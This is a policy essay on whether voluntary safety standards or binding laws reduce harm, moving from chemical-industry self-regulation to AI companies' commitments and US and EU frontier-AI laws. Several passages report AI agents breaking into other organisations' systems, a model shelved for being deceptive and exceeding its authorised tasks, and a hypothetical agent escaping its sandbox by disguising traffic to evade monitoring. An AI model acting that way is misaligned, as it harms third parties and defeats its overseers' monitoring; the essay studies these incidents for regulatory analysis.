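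This reasoning fails if Dow's engineers in New Jersey send a cleaner process to their colleagues in Louisiana. The researchers ran statistical checks for such problems, but the size of the effect depends on the details of the calculation. In the earlier version, which covered fewer plants, they found increases of 7–9% in some calculations and no significant change in others.

The two teams therefore disagree about whether Responsible Care had no effect on pollution or increased it. They studied different years, measured pollution differently and corrected for self-selection in different ways. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also argue that King and Lenox used unreliable production figures, since a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Neither team found that the programme reduced pollution. The programme could have increased pollution if neighbours and campaigners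 relaxed once a company had joined, which is the smoke screen King and Lenox describe, but neither study observed this directly.

### What outside auditors changed

Many people blamed these results on the lack of independent checks. From 2005 the association required all members to hire accredited auditors and to complete their first audits by the end of 2007.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification began with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. They found no statistically significant effect on average. Certification may have had an effect too small to detect in their data, but a large improvement is unlikely.

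An early draft of the study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), points to a likely reason. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but they didn't require any particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals and tidy records could pass. Laws and regulations also came to cover more of the activities in Responsible Care, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, so companies outside the programme had to do much of the same work.

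Certification sometimes gets better results. In two studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, certified plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care modelled its own certificate on ISO 14001, so the content of the audit can't fully explain the difference in results between the two programs. Companies usually chose ISO 14001 certification, whereas Responsible Care's members had to accept audits or leave the association. Companies that volunteer for an audit may be unusually committed to improving.

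King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance. He and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which is backed by a federal regulator. Evidence on certification fits this view, since auditors alone seem to have added little.

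### Fewer accidents, perhaps

Responsible Care's members also promised to run safer plants. The evidence on this promise is more favourable, although a simple comparison shows members having more accidents than non-members. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had 1.59 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, and non-members had 1.12.

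But members' plants were also larger and did more hazardous work, and companies with more to fear from accidents may have been keener to join. The researchers corrected for this with another instrument, based on strict federal limits for certain air pollutants. A company that has to cut those pollutants anyway gives up less by joining Responsible Care, but filtering chimney emissions does not prevent explosions. They then estimated that the programme prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

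The 69% figure is too uncertain to rely on, although its direction is encouraging. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The model also yields the impossible result that, without the programme, members would have had 6.7 accidents per 100 plants from chemical processes or breaches of the codes, but only 4.3 per 100 plants in total. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

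In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found that, across 1,136 plants, the audits introduced in 2005 had no significant further effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why the programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion is expensive for the company, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention to safety. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to people living nearby. Chief executives who had to report to one another on safety may have started doing what was already in their companies' interest.

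If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary rules should work best against failures that hurt the company or its customers. If a software company stops its agent from paying forged invoices sent to a hospital, it keeps the hospital as a customer. But a developer that delays a release for eight weeks to look for dangers to the public pays the whole cost of the delay and receives little of the benefit.

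### Scoring the White House promises

No comparable research exists on AI, because nobody collects data on AI failures the way the US government collects data on toxic chemicals. Researchers have mostly examined what companies publish about themselves.

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, share information about risks, protect their model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

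*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. The researchers looked for answers in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

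The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. The researchers did not credit any company with helping citizens understand the technology.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The study's summary gives an average of 17%, but its detailed results give 23%, because Palantir has a score of zero in the summary and full marks in the results table. Both averages are low, but that doesn't necessarily mean security is weak, since a company may have excellent defences and keep the details private to avoid helping thieves.

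High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92% on watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-made sound and images, partly because the half that made no sound or image models received the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%.

The Frontier Model Forum's six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. But the Forum admits only companies that already publish safety guidelines, so its members would probably have scored well without it. Most of them also got a point for membership itself, because one criterion was belonging to a group that shares information about risks. Wang and colleagues have no scores from before the White House commitments, so they can't tell how much the commitments changed any company's behaviour.

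### Twenty signatures in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies first signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, included a promise that was easier to check. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework describing the risks it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The law firm Freshfields notes that companies were to release these details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

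Many companies only just met the deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, as the French summit approached. This timing is some of the best evidence that a voluntary AI commitment changed what companies did, since no law required the documents and there was no obvious commercial reason for three rivals to finish them in the same fortnight.

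Eight of the twenty signatories still had no full framework in late 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework at all, including Mistral and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework limited to AI that runs on its devices. The other signatories took no action against these eight and had no agreed way to do so.

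The published frameworks also vary greatly in how much they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare the twelve available frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible criteria can't fully explain the low scores.

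Much of the problem is the wording. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues found that many use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most companies also say they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development.

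Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, the non-profit that developed the benchmark they used, and a stricter or more lenient group would have given different scores. They also scored only what companies wrote down. A developer may test carefully despite having a vague framework, or ignore a good framework when a rival is about to release a better model.

Indices that appear regularly, such as the Future of Life Institute's, can at least show changes over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions about how they build their models and how people use them. Its average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the lower average doesn't prove that any one company became more secretive.

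### Counting harm instead of documents

A company can raise its score on most of these measures by publishing a better document, without making its models any safer. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in the White House study, but their models were the ones that broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026. These break-ins don't make the scores worthless, because the two companies also build some of the most capable agents and run a great many of them, which gives them more chances to fail. But they do show that a disclosure score can be a poor guide to the number of accidents.

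To show that a standard reduces harm, researchers would need to count the same kind of incident at members and non-members, before and after the standard took effect. They would also need to know how much each company used its agents. Suppose members' agents caused 30 break-ins per 100 million hours of operation before the standard and 15 afterwards, while the rate for non-members fell from 20 to 14. The members' rate fell by 15, but it would probably have fallen by 6 without the standard, as the non-members' rate did. The best estimate of the standard's effect is therefore 9 fewer break-ins per 100 million hours.

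The count couldn't rely only on what companies chose to report, because a standard that encouraged honesty would then make its members look worse.

A new body such as SAFE could also make the comparison fairer from the start. If forty members volunteered to adopt a new rule on isolating agents, SAFE could draw lots and have twenty adopt it in January and the rest in July. The two groups would be similar on average, so any large difference between them before July would probably come from the rule. Aviation's reporting system began without such a comparison, which is one reason its effect on accidents is still hard to estimate.

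Researchers can't judge a standard by counting disasters of a kind that has never happened. A year without an AI-assisted epidemic, for example, is no evidence that a standard meant to prevent one is working. Researchers would have to measure something closer to the cause, such as how long a team of experts needs to get past each model's safeguards, and run the same test on members' and non-members' models. Even then, they would have to assume that a model that resists the experts would also resist a real attacker.

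### Promises kept, narrowed and dropped

Individual decisions offer another kind of evidence, because a company sometimes has to choose between keeping a promise and releasing a product. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Its policy required stronger safeguards for such a model, and it released the model with those safeguards. Because the policy had set out both the condition and the response in advance, it is a good explanation for what Anthropic did. About a week before the release, however, the company had made the policy's security requirement easier to meet by narrowing it to exclude some threats from its own staff.

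Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google said it was honouring them. The commitments require companies to be open about their safety work but set no deadline, so both sides could make a case. xAI did set itself a deadline. It published a draft of its framework in February 2025 and promised to finish it within three months, but didn't finish until August.

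Competition has led companies to weaken their promises openly. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk against their competitors in this way, and warn that this could lower standards across the industry. They also found that companies often revise their frameworks without listing or explaining the changes, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has made a sensible correction or weakened a commitment.

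In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that pausing alone would not make the world safer if less careful rivals continued. That may be true, but the promise had mattered because it applied even if rivals continued.

Later in the year, both companies held back. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

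OpenAI's decision is evidence that a company will give up a planned release when a model fails its internal tests. It's weaker evidence that shared standards change what companies do, because OpenAI cited its own requirements and had several other reasons to be cautious. Its models had broken into other companies' systems two months earlier, and another such incident could have brought much stricter regulation. The model may also have been a bad product, since a hospital is unlikely to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. California can now fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, but the maximum of $1 million per violation is far less than a major release is worth. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay cost it weeks of sales at most.

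Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also said Anthropic would not release new frontier models to the public until its filters against misuse improved. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and no industry standard required it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

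Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic was holding back a model even though no such promise required it to. Anyone who had judged the company only by its written policy would have expected it to release the model.

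## How do binding laws compare?

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI chose to hold models back in the autumn of 2026, but other leaders might have chosen differently. Binding laws take some of these decisions away from companies. As of December 2026, the three laws that matter most to frontier developers are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The United States has no equivalent federal law.

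The three laws mostly require developers to follow a written method for managing risks, publish much of that method and report serious incidents. Many companies had already promised to do these things, but a developer can't opt out of a law, and a public authority can penalise it for a breach. None of the laws makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

### Who has to do what

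| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that offer models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
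| Main duties | Documentation and a summary of training data; for the most powerful models, also testing, security and incident reports | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, and incident reports | The same, plus registration and a fee |
| Who enforces | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The state's Attorney General | The state's Attorney General, and an office in the Department of Financial Services |
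| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| When it applies | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act sorts AI systems into tiers by risk and places most of its duties on high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets into a university. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, an AI agent is not automatically high-risk. The hospital's invoice agent is probably outside that tier, because paying bills does not fall under any of the eight areas of use the Act lists.

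Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties that apply however their customers use the models. They must document how they built and tested a model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, so the software company behind the invoice agent should learn some of what it would otherwise have to take on trust.

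The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations). Its developer must then also test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires any developer above that threshold to publish a short report with each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. They must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

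New York's legislators passed a much stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version drops the ban, lowers the largest penalty to $3 million, and includes long passages that match California's law word for word.

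The text from the New York State Legislature still differs from California's law in a few ways. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must register with the state and pay a share of oversight costs, and they can face a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too, but the Attorney General's penalties apply only to large ones.

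There has been little enforcement so far. In Europe, the AI Office has had the power to fine model developers for only four months, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. In California, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. As of early December 2026, no fines were publicly known under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

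### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could pre-empt, or override, the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

The latest attempt is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state and local laws on AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it. If passed as written, the draft would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The effect on safety would depend on how much the federal framework required in their place.

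Developers argue that they shouldn't have to follow a different rule in every state. The two states have partly addressed this objection for incident reports. Each lets its officials designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as its own, and developers can then follow that rule instead, though they would still have to send New York a copy of each report. Congress could therefore spare developers from duplicate reporting without overriding any state law.

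### One escaped agent under each law

Suppose that on Monday 4 January 2027, three days after New York's law takes effect, a large developer's agent leaves its sandbox and reads a supplier's confidential files. The developer finds out the same day. Its model exceeds every threshold, and customers in California, New York and the EU already use it.

| Rule | Does the developer have to report? | To whom | Latest date |
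|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Probably not, unless the agent deceived the developer | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Thursday 7 January |
| EU Code of Practice, if the developer signed it | Probably, if the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | The AI Office | Saturday 9 January |
| SB 53 | Probably not, unless the agent deceived the developer | The Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 19 January |
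| EU AI Act itself | Only if the break-in caused serious harm of a listed kind | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |

California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Both states also require reports of harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A supplier's files are rarely worth that much, though an extremely valuable trade secret might be, since both states count intangible property. New York, however, disregards any fall in the supplier's share price.

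The remaining possibility is deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The agent may well have used deception if it disguised its traffic as a routine software update to get past the monitoring, but it used none if it escaped through a network connection that a cloud provider had left open.

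Even then, the developer's lawyers could dispute whether a test of the agent's hacking skills was "designed to elicit" the deception, and whether the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer judges both points first, and if it decides it has nothing to report, the state may never learn that either was in doubt.

The July break-ins had already exposed this gap. Pho reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. New York's legislators had adopted the same definition before the break-ins.

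European law is unclear for other reasons. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Reading commercial secrets might amount to serious harm to property, but the Act sets no figure for how much harm is serious. If the files contained personal data, the developer might instead have to report a breach of fundamental rights.

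The Code of Practice is more definite. Developers that signed it agreed to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if they only reasonably suspect that the model caused it. They have two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, ten if somebody dies, and fifteen for other serious harm.

The answer could change if the agent was running on an unreleased model. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. That argument is harder for developers that signed the code, because they agreed to manage risks both before and after release. New York's law might not cover the incident if the developer built the model in California and nobody had yet used it in New York.

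None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the supplier, whereas SAFE's draft would have the developer do so as soon as possible. If the supplier's files contain personal details of people in the EU, the supplier may itself have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach. The supplier could not get the developer's report from California or New York, because both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. A supplier that discovers the break-in itself can report it to either state, but officials don't have to review reports from the public.

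When the legal deadlines start depends on what the developer knows, whereas SAFE leaves the starting point open. New York's wording is the most careful. The 72 hours start when the developer decides that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't delay the deadline by postponing the decision. However, the deadline doesn't address developers that never check their logs.

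Unlike aviation's reporting system, these laws also don't separate learning from punishment. New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the Attorney General, who can sue the developer, and neither state promises leniency to a company that reports. A legal duty to report makes silence only slightly riskier, because a developer that expects a report to cost it $50 million in lawsuits won't report just to avoid a $1 million penalty for hiding the incident.

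Ordinary law can apply where the AI laws don't. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs rely on California's computer fraud law and argue that its agents' autonomy doesn't excuse OpenAI. The RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue under it but leaves their rights under other laws intact.

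### European codes and standards with a law behind them

The AI Act's duties for model developers are short and general, and the Code of Practice turns them into procedures. The AI Office organised the drafting, and independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led it. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies may sign only part of it, as xAI did with the safety and security chapter.

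Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Like any company that doesn't sign, Meta has to show compliance another way. The Commission has warned these companies to expect more requests for information. It can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Refusal therefore means more legal work and some loss of goodwill for Meta, which a company of its size can manage. A small developer would find it much harder to design its own way of showing compliance and persuade the AI Office to accept it.

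Legal backing can make a promise enforceable, as the case of the French developer Mistral shows. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing the framework they called for, and the other signatories could do nothing about it. It also signed the EU code, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to write such a framework and send it to the AI Office. If one of Mistral's models poses systemic risk, a regulator can demand the document and fine the company for failing to manage the risks.

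Europe also relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that turn a law's general requirements into specific ones. Private non-profit bodies write them at the Commission's request. A company that follows a standard is legally presumed to meet the parts of the law it covers, so most companies would rather wait for the standard than guess what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight requires.

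For the AI Act, the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and companies complained that they would have to comply without knowing how. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards weren't ready. The rules will now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

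Unelected private committees therefore helped delay a public law by a year or more. They may have acted in good faith, since the experts had to agree on methods for a technology that kept changing, and many of them also had other jobs. But companies that dislike a law have less reason to hurry when a late standard may postpone it. The Act lets the Commission write specifications itself if the standards are late or inadequate. A government that relies on outside bodies needs such a fallback and the staff to use it.

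### The White House accord

Press reports use two names for the two-page American agreement of 29 September 2026. Mascellino, in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed, and so did Elon Musk, whose company is listed as either xAI or its owner, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

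The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

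The accord initially set no deadlines. After a meeting with the government's Super Intelligence Force, each company agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

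If the developer whose agent escaped on 4 January had signed the accord, it should already have hired an auditor, but its minimum standards might still be four weeks away. The accord would require it to repair the fault and keep its board committee informed, but not to tell the government, the supplier or the public.

The accord has more specific dates than the 2023 White House commitments but no better remedy for breaches. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. According to the document, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

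Outside opinion is divided. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the commitment as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

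By January, outsiders will be able to check whether each company has named an auditor, but they can judge how good the auditor is only if the companies publish what it was allowed to examine and what it found.

### What a law can do that a consortium cannot

A law's clearest advantage is that it covers companies that would never volunteer. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and many developers of open-weight models have stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, but the AI Act applies to all of them if they offer their models in Europe. This matters most for careless companies, which a voluntary body can't force to join and may not want as members.

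The AI Act also covers developers outside the EU, such as those in California or Hangzhou, if they offer a model in the EU or if people there use their AI systems' output. But fines would be hard to collect from a company with no European office or assets, and a developer can avoid the Act by keeping a model off the European market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold some new models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. A consortium could in principle cover the whole world without these problems, but existing consortia have attracted few Chinese developers.

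Penalties vary widely, and a binding law can still be too weak to deter a violation. In the earlier example, a developer would lose $200 million in sales by spending eight weeks on testing. If its annual revenue is $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $1.2 billion, and a one-in-five chance of paying it costs the developer $240 million on average. That is just enough to make testing worthwhile, if the Act required those tests and the Commission imposed the maximum. In California a single violation costs at most $1 million, so skipping the tests would be more profitable even if the developer were certain to be caught. A consortium that controlled access to important customers could punish the developer more severely than California can. FINRA has similar power over brokers, though it has a federal law behind it.

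The AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead rely on what developers publish and report. Neither law creates inspectors, although an attorney general who suspects a violation can use the office's ordinary powers of investigation. METR's staff inside Anthropic probably see more from day to day than any regulator does, but Anthropic can end that arrangement, while a company can be fined for refusing the AI Office's requests.

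Both state laws also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbid large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. A consortium can put the same rules in its membership agreement, but it would have to investigate a powerful member to enforce them.

### Slow revision, few staff and too much paper

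Legislators have trouble keeping up with the technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that advances in AI had made the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete, according to Duball. The states' reliance on training computation has a similar weakness. As developers find more efficient methods, they can build equally capable models with less computation, so a dangerous model may stay below 10²⁶ operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition, but the legislature would have to pass any change.

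Voluntary rules are quicker to write than laws, but they don't always take effect sooner. SAFE's drafters published their text nineteen days after Hugging Face detected the July intrusion, and the text covered the kind of break-in that SB 53 had missed. Four months later, nobody was reporting to SAFE. Developers had to comply with SB 53 three months after Newsom signed it at the end of September 2025. A legislature can set a starting date once it agrees on a law, while a consortium has to persuade its members one at a time.

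A law can also give officials room to adapt. New York's office can write rules to carry out the RAISE Act and consider further reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask developers about break-ins that hurt nobody. A developer could argue in court that such a rule goes beyond the definition the legislature chose. Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, according to Spangler in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

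According to Spangler's title, that office hired its first full-time employee only in September. New York's Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November and was still recruiting for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A few new staff will have to judge the frameworks of companies that employ many of the world's leading AI researchers. Developers have far more expertise, which is the best argument for letting them help write the rules. New York's fee on large developers could narrow that gap by paying for public staff without letting the companies choose them.

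Gardhouse and colleagues describe a similar problem in Europe, where governments struggle to provide the deep technical knowledge and expensive institutions needed to oversee AI agents. The AI Act also divides enforcement between the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise many of the systems built on them. If an agent pays a forged invoice, officials may have to establish whether the model or the surrounding software failed before they know which of them should handle the case.

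The most serious weakness of the state laws is that they can reward careful drafting. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes developers' duty under SB 53 as explaining "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The state doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Suppose one developer promises to halt a release whenever a test shows a dangerous ability, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both release a dangerous model, California has a good case against the first but a poor one against the second. The penalty for breaking a framework therefore gives lawyers a reason to write it vaguely, as the dispute over OpenAI's coding model illustrates.

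The law makes it harder to revise a framework without explanation, a practice Stelling and colleagues found to be common. In California, and from January in New York, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It can still drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it explains why.

Minimum standards set by the state would address the problem more directly, because a vague framework would no longer be enough. California released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight on 18 November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out its frontier AI law will affect how the rest of the United States and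 other countries govern AI.

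## What gives a private body the right to set safety rules?

Californians who think *SB 53* is too weak can vote for different legislators, but a patient who thinks an industry consortium lets hospitals delete their AI agents' logs too soon can't vote the consortium out, even though its rule may determine whether she ever learns what happened to her records. Political theorists call a rule-maker's right to make rules that others should accept "legitimacy". A private body can't get legitimacy from an election, so its defenders have to justify its authority on other grounds.

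Six companies can promise to test their own models more carefully without anyone's permission. But once hospitals refuse to buy models that fail the companies' test, or a legislature writes the test into law, the companies need a better justification, because they are deciding how much risk other people will bear.

### A say, a fair procedure and good results

In 1999, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the people the rules affect, usually through elections, and output legitimacy comes from rules that solve those people's problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how decisions are made. Decision-makers earn it by working efficiently, answering for their decisions, letting the public see what they are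 doing and listening to organised groups.

Both scholars were writing about the European Union, but their tests also work for a consortium that requires hospitals to keep an agent's logs for a year. A rule-maker can do well on one test and badly on another. The rule has input legitimacy if patients and suppliers helped to choose the period. It has throughput legitimacy if they could read the draft, object and get a reasoned answer. It has output legitimacy if a year is long enough to investigate most failures.

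| Rule-maker | Do those affected have a say? | Is the procedure open? | Do the results serve them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | People living near a plant have no vote | No, the ratings are confidential | Probably, with a federal regulator behind it |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Sponsors hold most of the votes, though anyone can comment | Yes, with public discussions and archives | Unknown |
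| California Legislature (*SB 53*) | Yes, through elections | Yes, with a public bill and recorded votes | Only partly, since the law missed the break-ins of July 2026 |

A fair procedure can't make up for the lack of a vote. Schmidt argues that consulting interest groups can supplement elected representation but not replace it, and she repeats the point in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), while calling a good procedure indispensable. A consumer group can comment on fifty drafts and still have no power to change any of them. Groups that do have power may also agree on something bad for everyone else. For example, a developer and a hospital might both want to delete logs after a month to save on storage, which would harm the patient.

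Scharpf concluded that the EU had to rely mainly on results for its legitimacy, because Europeans lacked the shared identity that makes people willing to accept being outvoted. A worldwide AI standards body would face a worse version of this problem, since no single electorate covers everyone who uses the models. It would have to justify its authority by its procedures and results, and there is little evidence yet that voluntary AI standards reduce harm.

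### What companies can offer

The usual case for private standards starts with expertise, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected industry to fund. Developers also know where their models fail. This is a good reason to include their engineers in the discussions, but a weaker one for letting them make the final decision. An engineer can estimate how often an agent will pay a forged invoice, but whether paying one forgery in ten thousand is acceptable depends on who loses the money.

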